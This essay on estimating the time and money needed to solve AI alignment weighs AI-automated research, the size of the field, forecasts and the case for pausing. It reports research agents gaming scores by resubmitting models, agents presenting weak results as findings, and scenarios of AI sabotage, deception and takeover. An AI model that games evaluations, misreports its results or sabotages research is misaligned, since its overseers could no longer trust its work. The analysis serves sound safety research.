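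Resolution's founders argue that different kinds of research need to influence one another continually. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get only six exchanges. This seems to conflict with the claim that most of the problems are modular. Both could be true, because a specialist can prove a stated theorem alone, but deciding which theorem would make an AI system safer requires people who understand several areas.

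The founders also say choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Irving hopes the missing definitions in alignment are fairly shallow, since so few people have looked for them, and that some could take only six months to a year to find. Most of the work could be divided up soon afterwards. If alignment instead needs decades of deep theory first, as Soares fears, outside specialists can still solve the problems on AISI's list, but some of their answers may not be used in the theory that eventually works.

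## AI systems as a large parallel research workforce

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that planned to hand the remaining alignment problems to an AI researcher. In 2023 he told the AXRP podcast that automated researchers might do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". At 1,000 person-years a week, the 36,000 to 270,000 person-years suggested earlier for the whole task would take about eight months to five years.

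The plan can look circular, because people would have to align the AI researcher before it could help them align anything else. Carlsmith concluded in an April 2025 essay that this doesn't rule the plan out. An AI that only matches the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to align than a superintelligence, and he expects it to be much easier. So anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align the AI researcher, and would then have its help.

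### More researchers or faster ones

Leike's figure combines two possible gains. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, and each copy may also think faster than a person. At human speed, doing 1,000 person-years of work in a week takes about 52,000 copies. On Soares's toy task, which has four 25-year chains and 180 five-year pieces, those copies would complete no chain or piece in the first week and would need 25 years to finish the task. If each copy thought 1,000 times as fast as a person, 52 copies could also do 1,000 person-years of work in a week, and they would finish the whole task in about nine days.

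Faster thinking speeds up only the thinking part of a research step. If a quarter of the time in every step is spent waiting for an experiment to run or a model to train, and nothing shortens that wait, faster thinking can't make the research more than four times as fast.

| Researchers | Speed of thought | Finish if every step is pure thinking | Finish if a quarter of each step is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
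| 40 | Human | 25 years | 25 years |
| 40,000 | Human | 25 years | 25 years |
| 40 | 10 times human | 2.5 years | 8.1 years |
| 40 | 1,000 times human | 9 days | 6.3 years |

This is a reason for hope about foundational research in particular. Such research may contain the longest chains, but philosophers and mathematicians spend little time waiting for experiments, so faster thought would shorten those chains more than the chains in most engineering. This would help only if AI systems can do foundational research well. If they can't, a developer mainly gets extra copies to do work that people could already divide up, and Trammell's ceiling may limit how many of those copies are useful.

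### One task in ten

Soon after Leike's interview, a writer on the Alignment Forum used Amdahl's law to calculate how much the remaining human work would limit the speedup from AI. In this version of the earlier formula, s is the share of the work that people still do, and n is how many times faster the AI works than a person.

Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks that each take a person an hour. If AI does 90 of them instantly and a person does the other ten, the project takes ten hours instead of 100, so it goes ten times as fast. As long as people have to do 10% of the tasks, the speed-up can't exceed ten, however good the AI gets. If the AI is ten times as fast as a person, the speed-up is about 5.3.

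Doing 1,000 years of work each week means working 52,000 times as fast, which requires automating about 99.998% of the work. The writer thought it more realistic that AI would write whole papers and people would read them. If a paper takes a person 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate, research goes 100 times as fast, or about two years of progress a week.

The limit of ten depends on whether the human tasks can be done in parallel. If the ten tasks are separate papers to check, ten people can check them in an hour. But if somebody has to use each result to decide what to do next, the decisions have to be made one after another, and hiring more people doesn't speed them up. The speed-up also depends heavily on evaluating a paper in one hour. If a new definition of manipulation took 50 hours to assess, the speed-up would fall from 100 to two.

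### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI systems research problems on which success could be measured. The problems covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving people, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked side by side for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a way to train the behaviour out of a small model, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and posted the result on a forum the other copies could read. The copies weren't allowed to imitate a stronger model or use the test questions.

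For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents hadn't been optimizing for. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The human ideas were easy to beat on three of the seven failures, because none scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

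An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a person received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding computing for experiments, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Waiting for training already limited the agents' speed. If five agents made 150 attempts in 48 hours, each attempt took about 96 minutes, including roughly 30 minutes of training. An agent that thought instantly would have been only about three times as fast.

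In an early test closer to Leike's plan, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the unfinished model had already received some relevant training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

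Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. They excluded these methods from the results, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid being caught.

### Two questions without a score

The results were much worse when agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and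 money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The engineering was adequate. The agents surveyed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested these hypotheses on data sets too small to give a clear answer, dropped them, and presented the weak negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

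The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that human experts later criticized. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money didn't stop them. More copies making the same decisions probably wouldn't have got much further.

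Two questions are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own favourite answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, so their current results are better evidence about AI systems in mid-2026 than about later ones.

In later work, the gains are clearest on tasks that have a score. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build parts of AI systems, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the existing systems used for comparison on several of them, including the first stage of training a language model. No agent beat the comparison system on post-training, the later stage that Chen and colleagues worked on, though Opus 5.5 came close, scoring 0.533 against 0.539. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a gap between agents' ability to carry out a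 plan and their ability to choose a good one. In one preliminary run, Anthropic's Fable 5 spent about 72% of its time finding out why training was slow. It had 83 minutes left for training and testing, and achieved no reliable improvement.

Researchers have also started to let agents choose the research question. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) proposes candidate questions, has another AI criticize the top five, and decides which criticisms to accept. This works only if AI systems can tell a promising idea from a poor one. *rTaste* (2026) cites one study in which automated judges only partly reproduced experts' preferences, and another in which they did little better than chance.

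### Judging work that nobody can test

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge the results. In "number go up" research, a score measures improvement, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. In normal science there may be no single score, but experiments or proofs still rule out some answers. The two NeurIPS questions were of this kind. In conceptual research, people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement that way much weaker.

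Foundational research is partly normal science, because people can check a proof, and partly conceptual, because they can often only argue about whether its definitions are right. The 2026 experiments therefore provide little evidence about the conceptual part. An agent that struggles to judge whether an experiment was large enough seems unlikely to judge well whether a definition captures what people care about, though this is a guess.

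Judgement matters because developers improve an AI's work by telling good results from bad ones. If they can't, the AI may learn to echo reviewers' opinions or cheat on their checks, or the reviewers may not know how to interpret its work.

When people review a human colleague's work, they can rely partly on what they know about the colleague. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligent suspect, who could have invented it. A reviewer can also usually assume that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may not be able to assume this about an AI.

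People also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, as Wentworth and Soares do about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). So a developer who wants an AI to match the best human experts first has to decide who those experts are.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that if developers train an AI on reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Some may not look like human mistakes. For example, an AI might put "scheming" in the name of a test file, so the model being tested can see what the test is for.

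Carlsmith describes other problems, besides judgement, that could block the plan. An AI with goals of its own might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of excellent work to learn from, and companies might not give automation the effort, computing power or time it needs. He considers the practical problems very serious and has no clever answer to them.

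Wei Dai worries that developers wouldn't know what to train an AI to do if they wanted it to be better at philosophy than people, which is a more basic problem than unreliable reviewers. People know what makes a mathematical proof valid, so they can train an AI to produce valid proofs, but nobody understands in the same way what makes a philosophical argument good, or how philosophers make progress when they do. An AI that copied philosophers might copy their mistakes as well.

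A comment on Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, warns that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. This is because developers of more capable AI can fall back on objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, while alignment has to rely on human judgement.

Leike replies to such doubts that checking research is easier than producing it, and he extends this claim to alignment research in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. But a critic commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that choosing the proposals that look best to reviewers also favours the ones that fool them.

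The two sides may have different standards in mind. Reviewers don't have to recognise every good proposal, because if they miss half, the AI can produce twice as many. But producing more proposals doesn't make up for accepting a bad one, so Leike's claim has to hold for errors of that kind.

Carlsmith's own reply is to automate the testable work first, then use that work to improve the methods for judging the rest. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They can train an AI on the easiest problems and see whether its skill carries over to the second level, which is some evidence about the third. This test fails if the AI is deliberately misleading them. He also points out that companies need to evaluate hard-to-check work in business and biology, so a lot of money will go into the problem anyway. And the AI only has to be as good as a top human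 researcher at first, so people don't yet need to judge superhuman work.

This plan is reasonable, and the AI reviewers did find real faults in the two rejected papers. That is only slight evidence for the plan, because both papers were bad and nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. The plan also leaves conceptual research until last, when there might be little time before much more powerful systems arrive.

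### A thousand copies of one researcher

Even if an AI becomes as good as a top human researcher, a thousand copies of it will be less useful than a thousand such people, because the copies learned from the same data and may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten AI-written papers that each contain evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, they may share a flaw, like the research directions discussed earlier.

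We can put a number on the loss for a simple case. Let n copies each estimate how risky a system is, let all of them be equally accurate, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with ρ in place of the human share. If ρ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten copies are equivalent to about five independent judges, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than ten. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from copy to copy but leaves the shared ones.

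Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how similar AI-generated research ideas are to one another. They had five agent designs and five language models generate 219,655 ideas from recent papers in 155 areas of science, then converted each idea into a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. The average distance between two AI ideas from the same area was 0.554, about 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from than later human work was.

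Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, so mixing models would recover only about a third of the difference. The pattern held in 11 of 12 fields, and the exception was mathematics, which is mildly encouraging for alignment theory. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range of ideas. We can't infer from a 7.5% smaller distance how many fewer approaches the agents would try, so we can't use Tang and Yang's result in the earlier formula for the number of approaches covered.

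Measures like this can also mistake a shared style for a shared idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. On average, the 50 answers most similar to one another came from about eight different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with clearly different ideas still passed the earlier study's threshold for similarity, simply because both responded to the same question.

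Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but there were many rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) found prompts less effective, because they made individual ideas more novel but the models as a group still proposed similar ones. Neither study was about research ideas.

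The automated alignment researchers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues converged on similar methods. Of their methods for stopping a model from agreeing with false beliefs, 98% used the same basic technique, and 95% of those against power seeking used another. The agents may have converged because they had read the same survey of the literature and could see which methods were winning, not necessarily because they were copies. People in that position also crowd together. Sharing through a forum seemed to help the agents. In single runs, those with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for those without it.

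Runs with more varied ideas didn't score better either. When each attempt gets a score within an hour or two, copies can abandon a bad approach quickly, so it does little harm if they all start with the same one. The harm could be much greater in foundational research, where an approach might take years of thought before anyone sees that it fails.

Chen and colleagues also had an AI judge reject methods that weren't novel enough, to force some variety. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for false agreement and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas had scored 36 and 41. In the later audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on false agreement. Giving five agents five different human ideas to start from made no difference.

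Developers can control exactly what each copy of an AI reads, which nobody can do with people. They could give several groups of copies different starting papers and, as with groups of people, keep the groups from seeing each other's answers until the end. This wouldn't remove mistakes that every copy learned in training, so some groups would also need to use people or differently trained models.

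## What the estimates imply for timelines and funding

Even when AI systems do much of the alignment research, people have to direct it and check the results, and there aren't many people to do that. In September 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

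### Counting the researchers

The writer searched for organisations with Google's Gemini, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each did safety work. The technical list has 620 active researchers, including 50 at the UK AI Security Institute and 40 at Anthropic. Their number has grown by roughly 21% a year since 2010, doubling every 3.6 years.

The list overcounts some groups and undercounts or omits others. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without calling it that. The LessWrong estimate of around 10,000 person-years since 2001 used a wider definition, which includes part-time work. If the field has always grown by 21% a year, that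 total implies the equivalent of about 1,900 full-time researchers today.

Conference papers also suggest that the list misses a lot of people. Another project used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, and it classed 2,328 as AI safety papers. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, when there were already 999 such papers with one of the year's three conferences still to come. Of the 954 whose full text the project could retrieve, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder that it tracked.

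Still, the number of papers may be growing much faster than useful work on alignment. A quarter of the safety papers are about attacks on models or red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. The project didn't score how relevant each paper is to the most serious risks, because AI models judge this poorly and people disagree about it.

Only 12 of the 620 researchers on the 2025 list (2%) are at active organisations labelled as agent foundations or theory. Adding groups that work on learning theory, provable safety, human values and similar subjects brings the total to 37, or 6%. These counts leave out theorists at places such as the UK AI Security Institute, because the list gives each organisation a single label and puts the institute under evaluations. Resolution has also hired nearly 30 people since the list was made. A tenth of the field is therefore a generous but not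 absurd guess for the share doing foundational research.

Philanthropic money for this work comes largely from one funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears 120 times in the safety papers' acknowledgements, while the next philanthropic funder appears only 10 times. There seem to be plenty of applicants. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later. The LessWrong writer thinks a shortage of funding limits the field's growth more than a shortage of candidates or mentors does.

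### From people to years

Suppose N people are working on a task and their number grows at a continuous rate g. After t years they have done N(e^(gt) − 1)/g person-years of work. Setting this equal to the remaining work, W, gives the time they need:

t = ln(1 + gW/N) / g

Growth of 21% a year makes g about 0.19. At that rate, the number of researchers grew from 620 in September 2025 to about 750 a year later.

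| People doing relevant work now | 1,000 person-years left | 10,000 left | 100,000 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 (the wider definition) | 0.5 years | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 750 (the whole field, counted strictly) | 1.2 years | 6.6 years | 17 years |
| 75 (a tenth of it) | 6.6 years | 17 years | 29 years |
| 15 (2% of it) | 14 years | 25 years | 37 years |

If the field keeps growing, needing ten times as much work, or starting with a tenth as many people, adds at most about 12 years. An error in W therefore matters less than it would in a field of constant size. If the field stayed at 750 people, 100,000 person-years of work would take 133 years. Finishing in 17 years requires growing to about 20,000 researchers by the end. Foundational research is probably not growing as fast as the rest of the field, since the 2025 list marks MIRI's technical work as closed in 2024.

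The guess that alignment is 10% done implies that finishing it would take about 12 years if the field keeps growing at the same rate. If the field has always grown at rate g, the work so far is N/g, and multiplying that total by ten takes ln(10)/g years. N cancels out, so the answer is the same whether the field has done 3,600 person-years or 27,000. It is 8.4 years if alignment is 20% done and 24 years if it is 1% done. The estimate therefore depends much less on how researchers are counted than on a gut feeling about how far they have got.

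The LessWrong writer used similar arithmetic to argue that the field isn't on course. If the field grows by 20% a year, a task that is 10% done now will be about 25% done in five years. If it grew by 50% a year, the task would be about 40% done by then, and the time needed to finish it would fall from 12 years to about seven and a half. Some technology start-ups grow that fast for several years, but it is hard to train so many people at once.

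### Twelve years against the AI forecasts

The finishing times matter only in comparison with how soon people have to rely on the answer. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord put his median for transformative AI at 2038, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. If the alignment task is 10% done, it would be finished at almost exactly that date, so on his forecast the field would have about an even chance of finishing in time. But his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

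Other forecast timelines have since become much shorter, mainly because of a METR report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi summarises the report as finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

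Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then moved his median estimate for when AI will be able to fully automate AI research from about 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the group's members now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If 750 people divided the work perfectly, they wouldn't finish even a 1,000-person-year task until around the end of 2027.

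Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts are far too fast. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR's report was about Anthropic, but Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it hadn't published any as detailed as OpenAI's. The two findings could therefore both be right about different companies.

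These forecasts also refer to different events, from automating AI research to doubling the speed of science, which explains some, but not most, of the spread between them. The 750 researchers would finish a task of 10,000 person-years well before Erdil's date but years after Lifland's, so better estimates of W wouldn't settle whether there is enough time. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up AI development, the research will also finish sooner, but the earlier evidence suggests that the foundational part will benefit last.

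### What a finished job would cost

In a separate post about AI agents, Ord uses a METR chart to put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour at best, or $240,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. The experts in Chen and colleagues' experiment received $150 an hour, which would be $300,000 a year. Neither figure includes computing, offices or managers, so the lower one is close to a minimum.

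At $240,000 each, 750 researchers cost $180 million a year in salaries. Resolution's whole grant of up to $160 million would pay for fewer than 700 person-years, even if none of it went to computing. The total for a task also depends on the parallel-returns exponent, λ. The table below counts a person-year as what one of today's 750 researchers achieves in a year. If λ is 0.5, a field four times as large progresses only twice as fast. In the formula for the time, λg replaces g.

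| Work left, in person-years | Time if λ is 1 | Salaries | Time if λ is 0.5 | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 years | $240 million | 1.3 years | $260 million |
| 10,000 | 6.6 years | $2.4 billion | 8.6 years | $3.9 billion |
| 100,000 | 17 years | $24 billion | 27 years | $180 billion |

For a small task, λ hardly matters because the work ends before the field has grown much. For the largest task, it adds ten years and makes the work more than seven times as expensive, because most of the money pays people who join when the field is already crowded. The Apollo programme cost about $200 billion in today's money, so a government could afford the last figure, but it is far more than any grant-maker has offered for alignment.

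If the serial depth is 25 years and the chain starts now, nothing in the table will be finished before the early 2050s, regardless of spending. There would also be much less reason to hire, because today's 750 people could do almost 19,000 person-years of other work before the chain ends. Some of the chain may already be complete, because people have worked on the theory since at least 2001. If ten of those years went into necessary steps, 15 years are left.

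### Hire, wait or coordinate

If the work can be divided freely, a funder should pay for more people as soon as possible. Doubling the field tomorrow would finish a 100,000-person-year task about three and a half years sooner. Raising the field's annual growth from 21% to 50% would cut the time from 17 years to 10, so training programmes may be a better use of money than another team of existing researchers.

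When duplicated effort is the main problem, better coordination can save more time than recruitment. With λ at 0.5, doubling today's field saves about three years on the largest task. Raising λ to 0.75, through shared records of failed approaches or better division of the questions, would save six and a half years. Nobody has shown how to raise λ by that much in a research field, but even half the improvement would match the effect of hiring 750 people.

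If the task contains a long chain of steps that must be done in order, funders should find people to start on it now and support attempts to delay the AI systems that need the answer. One forum commenter compared the value of slowing AI down with that of doing alignment research. In a field of 750 people, an average researcher contributes 1/750 of each year's work, so someone who spends the year trying to slow AI down does as much good if they delay it by 1/750 of a year, or about 12 hours. This assumes the work divides perfectly. If the field is waiting for a chain to finish, a researcher who adds to the divisible work saves no time, but a 12-hour delay still gives the chain 12 more hours.

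Most attempts to slow AI down probably achieve nothing, and a few might backfire, so even a twelve-hour delay is harder to get than it sounds. Another commenter estimated that 100 times as many people were advancing AI as aligning it, which would make it much harder for any one person to affect the pace. The reply was that the number of people advancing AI cancels out when we compare slowing AI with aligning it. That isn't quite right, because more people building AI leave less time for alignment research but also make each further day of delay harder to get. Delay is particularly hard because companies lose money by waiting, whereas they may be glad to adopt a cheap safety method.

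### Which work should come early

In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord weighed serial depth against other reasons to work early or late. His main reason for waiting was that people judge distant risks poorly. A researcher who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind matters more, that policy work would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

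Other work is more valuable when done early. Changing a field's direction does more good before people have spent years going the wrong way. Learning a skill or making an organisation more efficient brings benefits for longer if it happens early. Ord emphasised growth most, and thought an hour of movement-building could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. He warned, though, that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most of the research on particular risks until later. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is real or that attracts academics to the field.

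That decade is now over. When Ord wrote, a survey of experts put human-level AI at around 2040 to 2050, so he had 25 to 35 years in mind. His reasoning now favours more direct research, because people know much better which systems they have to align and have less time left to benefit from growth.

Training new researchers adds more the longer we have before AI arrives. Suppose a researcher spends a year training somebody who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. If AI arrives in 12 years, the newcomer works for 11 of them, for a net gain of ten person-years after subtracting the trainer's year. If it arrives in two years, the net gain is zero, even if the newcomer is as good as the trainer from the first day.

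Nobody knows which of these cases is real, and Ord's 2026 essay is about how to plan in that situation. He thinks people should hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, since the world is least prepared for it. But he suspects that those who already work on AI risk are doing more than hedging and are betting on an early date. He estimates only about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that needs five years to have any effect, such as writing a book or founding a research field, keeps about 80% of its value. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

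Ord lists foundational research among such projects, but his advice depends heavily on his forecast. If there is a 50% chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028, a five-year project loses at least half its value, and probably much more. thezvi takes short timelines more seriously than Ord but similarly advises that plans shouldn't depend on having time after 2027 and should include a fallback in case AI takes longer.

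Ord's distribution gives between a 10% and a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives after a 25-year chain ends. That is high enough to justify the small cost of having a few people start on every plausible line of theory, but too low to justify relying on those lines. Twenty theorists at $240,000 each would cost under $5 million a year.

### What an extra year or two would buy

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying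 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them.

His plan has three parts. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

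Suppose critical AI would arrive in five years without a delay. By then the 750 researchers and their recruits would have done about 6,300 person-years of work. A two-year delay would bring this to 11,000, because the extra time comes when the field is at its largest. If the task needs 10,000 person-years and people can divide it freely, they would finish in time only with the delay. If it needs 100,000, the delay would raise the share they complete from 6% to 11%.

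Duplicated work makes a two-year delay less useful, but it strengthens the case for delay relative to hiring. With λ at 0.5, the field would do the equivalent of 4,800 person-years of work in five years and 7,500 in seven, and would need about 19 more months after that to reach 10,000. Extra people would help less than when λ is 1, but an extra year still gives everyone already in the field another year of work.

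If the obstacle is a 25-year chain of research, a two-year delay covers 8% of it. Two extra years were decisive in Soares's toy task, but here they would extend the time available from five years to seven, leaving the chain 18 years short. Amodei's argument gives some reason to think a short delay could help more than its length implies, if some chains couldn't begin until models were capable of deception.

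Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that, even with AI's help, people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so a slowdown of that length would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement.

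In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and thinks that companies can build it safely. He proposes legislation with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later models.

Lifland and his colleagues modelled what this would achieve if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. They estimated that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively. The uncertainty is large, but five months would give a field of 750 people only about 300 person-years of work.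 The measures available in late 2026 would therefore gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei wants.

Christiano now wants a longer delay too. Thezvi reports that in November 2026 he predicted that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. This is consistent with his 2013 argument about economic growth, because delaying only AI gives alignment more time without slowing everything else.

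### When waiting costs lives

Delay also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence might save many of them by curing disease and ageing (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people alive today can expect another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately then raises their average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be about 33%.

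Waiting can still be better if safety research is lowering the risk. In his basic model, existing people lose from each year of delay because some of them die, and gain because the launch becomes safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which research lowers the risk. It follows from his assumptions that waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

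(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the launch should wait until the risk is down to about 19%, which takes eight months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the launch should wait until the risk is down to 3.4%, which takes 2.6 years from 20% and 3.9 years from 50%. In this model, hiring or better coordination would make research reduce risk faster, so it would be best to launch at a lower risk, though not always at a later date.

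The formula assumes that every year of research makes the launch a little safer, which suits divisible work better than a long chain of sequential steps. If the risk instead stays constant until a 25-year chain is complete and then falls to zero, existing people with the same life expectancies gain from waiting only if the risk of launching now is above about 45%. If the risk is 20%, they gain only if the chain takes no more than nine years. On these assumptions, someone who thinks alignment is deeply serial but the danger is moderate would have to accept the risk of launching before the research is complete.

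Bostrom acknowledges that those assumptions leave out a lot. He counts only the interests of people alive now. Future generations would lose everything in a catastrophe and comparatively little from a delay, so anyone who gives them much weight should be willing to wait far longer. Even for existing people, the waits often become longer if they care less about years in the distant future, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Other things could go wrong during a delay, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

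A more detailed version of the model comes close to Amodei's year or two. Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the system to study. In one of his scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, then slow down. The best pause is then about 1.3 years, whether the risk is 20% or 50% when the system is ready. In many of his scenarios, it would be better to reach AGI sooner than planned and then pause, because researchers learn faster with the finished system.

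The rates in that scenario are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Hurrying makes sense if people can solve most of the remaining problems quickly by experimenting on the finished system. If the main obstacle is theoretical work that must be done in sequence, and the system can't speed it up or people can't trust it to help, hurrying loses years that the work needs, and a pause of 1.3 years wouldn't make up for them.
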